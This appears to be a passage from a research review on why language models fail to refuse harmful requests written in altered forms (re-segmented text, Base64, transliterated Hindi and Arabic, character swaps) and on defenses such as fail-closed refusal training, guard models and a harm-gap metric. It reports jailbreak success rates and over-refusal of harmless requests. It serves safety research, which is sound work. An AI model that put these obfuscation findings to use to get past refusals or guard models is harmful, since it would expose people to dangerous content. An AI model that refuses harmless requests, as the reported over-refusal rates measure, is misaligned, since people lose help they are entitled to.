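The trained model refused 6.8% of harmless requests that merely look harmful, compared with 6.5% before training, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. But the variation had to be large. After training on lightly re-segmented text, 16.5% of answers were still unsafe. The training also lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on a set of school math problems by 7.5 percentage points.

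Another defense changes the refusal mechanism itself. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that current models are "fail-open", meaning that they answer when one important refusal signal is missing. Their method finds a refusal direction, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction and blocks both, and repeats this for ten rounds. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far, the blocked hidden state is

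h′ = h − QQᵀh

The model can then learn to refuse only by using something outside those directions. Training keeps the model's predictions on harmless requests close to those of the original model.

Training with the new method cut the average jailbreak success rate from about 28% to 1.6% across five models and six kinds of jailbreak. The best competing defense reached 2.1%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant, but it refused more harmless requests. Models trained with the new method answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with about 95% before training. When all ten directions were blocked in Llama 3 8B after training, it gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests, compared with 97% for a version trained with just one direction blocked at a time.

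The main experiments did not test changes of case or spelling separately. Spreading refusal over several directions should help when the model represents the meaning of an altered request but one signal is too weak. It would help much less with forms the model can't read, because none of the directions would carry the relevant information. The method did worst against a jailbreak that rearranges the words of a request, which was the closest one tested to a change of written form. That jailbreak's success rate in Gemma 2 9B fell from 82% to 21.5%.

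Some developers also screen requests with a separate guard model, which can have the same weakness. According to *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), an early version of a small guard model missed 67.5% of harmful requests when the test replaced characters slightly differently from the training examples. A later version, trained with the matching replacements, missed 12.5%, though its training also changed in other ways. The guard model wrongly flagged 13.9% of altered harmless requests in Russian, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. During development, changes that reduced one kind of error on altered text repeatedly increased the other.

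### How well each explanation fits

The explanation that models fail to recover the words fits the results for the most heavily altered text. As it predicts, the models in Maddula's evaluation answered unrelated requests when given Base64 and rarely gave harmful answers. It fits less well where models can identify or decode a request but go off topic anyway. For the Qwen models given Hindi in Latin letters, the better explanation is clearly that they recover the words but don't use them.

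That explanation can't account for the re-segmented requests that OLMo 2 answered unsafely, because the model had to use much of their meaning to answer them. Narrow safety training explains this case better. The training results support it, since matching the forms on harmless requests helped little, but including harmful requests nearly solved the problem. It is also a reasonable explanation for low-resource languages, where a signal of harm often remains but doesn't lead to refusal. However, it predicts fluent harmful answers, which were rare for all the rewritings in Bin Safi's study.

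Late assembly has no direct support so far. If the signal of harm only arrived late, it should be present in the last layer, but Wolf and colleagues' probe of that layer missed 68% of the harmful requests whose segmentations were found by search. This counts against late assembly in OLMo 2, although the probe may miss a signal that differs in form from the usual one. A proper test would track both the recovered words and the signal of harm from layer to layer.

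Bin Safi similarly copied internal states from an ordinary request into its rewritten version. But states from an unrelated harmful request restored refusals about as well as those from the matching one, so the experiment couldn't show where the meaning of the particular request was lost.

### Larger models and simpler changes

The largest model in these experiments has 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a frontier model has. Size could matter a great deal, because the off-topic replies came mainly from models that read the altered text poorly. Maddula also tested gpt-oss-20B, but reported it separately because some of its settings changed partway through testing. That model misunderstood only 4% of requests written with digits in place of letters, and responded safely to 94%.

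A model that is better at reading a written form is not necessarily better at refusing harmful requests in it. Gemma 3 27B refused more of the Latin-letter Arabic requests than any other model in Bin Safi's study, at 74%, but it also had the highest rate of specific harmful content on that form, at 4%. Current frontier models can decode Base64 almost perfectly, so any failures to refuse harmful Base64 requests are more likely to come from narrow safety training than from failure to recover the words. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models' refusals, but it changes the style of requests, for example by presenting them as literary commentary, and not their spelling or capitalization.

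None of these experiments changed only the capitals or only the spaces in a request. The results for digits and Latin letters may not apply to capitals, because Dillitzer and colleagues found that models answer ordinary questions about as well when the whole prompt is in capitals. If models also understand harmful requests in capitals but refuse them less often, the explanation would have to differ from the one that fits Hindi written in Latin letters.

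A test of capitals or spacing would need harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) proposes measuring

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on matched harmless requests

If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones, the gap between the two rates is zero, because the model isn't distinguishing between them. In tests on ordinary text, four open models differed clearly in how often they refused harmful requests. On encoded text, that difference was barely larger than expected by chance, but the models differed clearly in how often they refused harmless requests.
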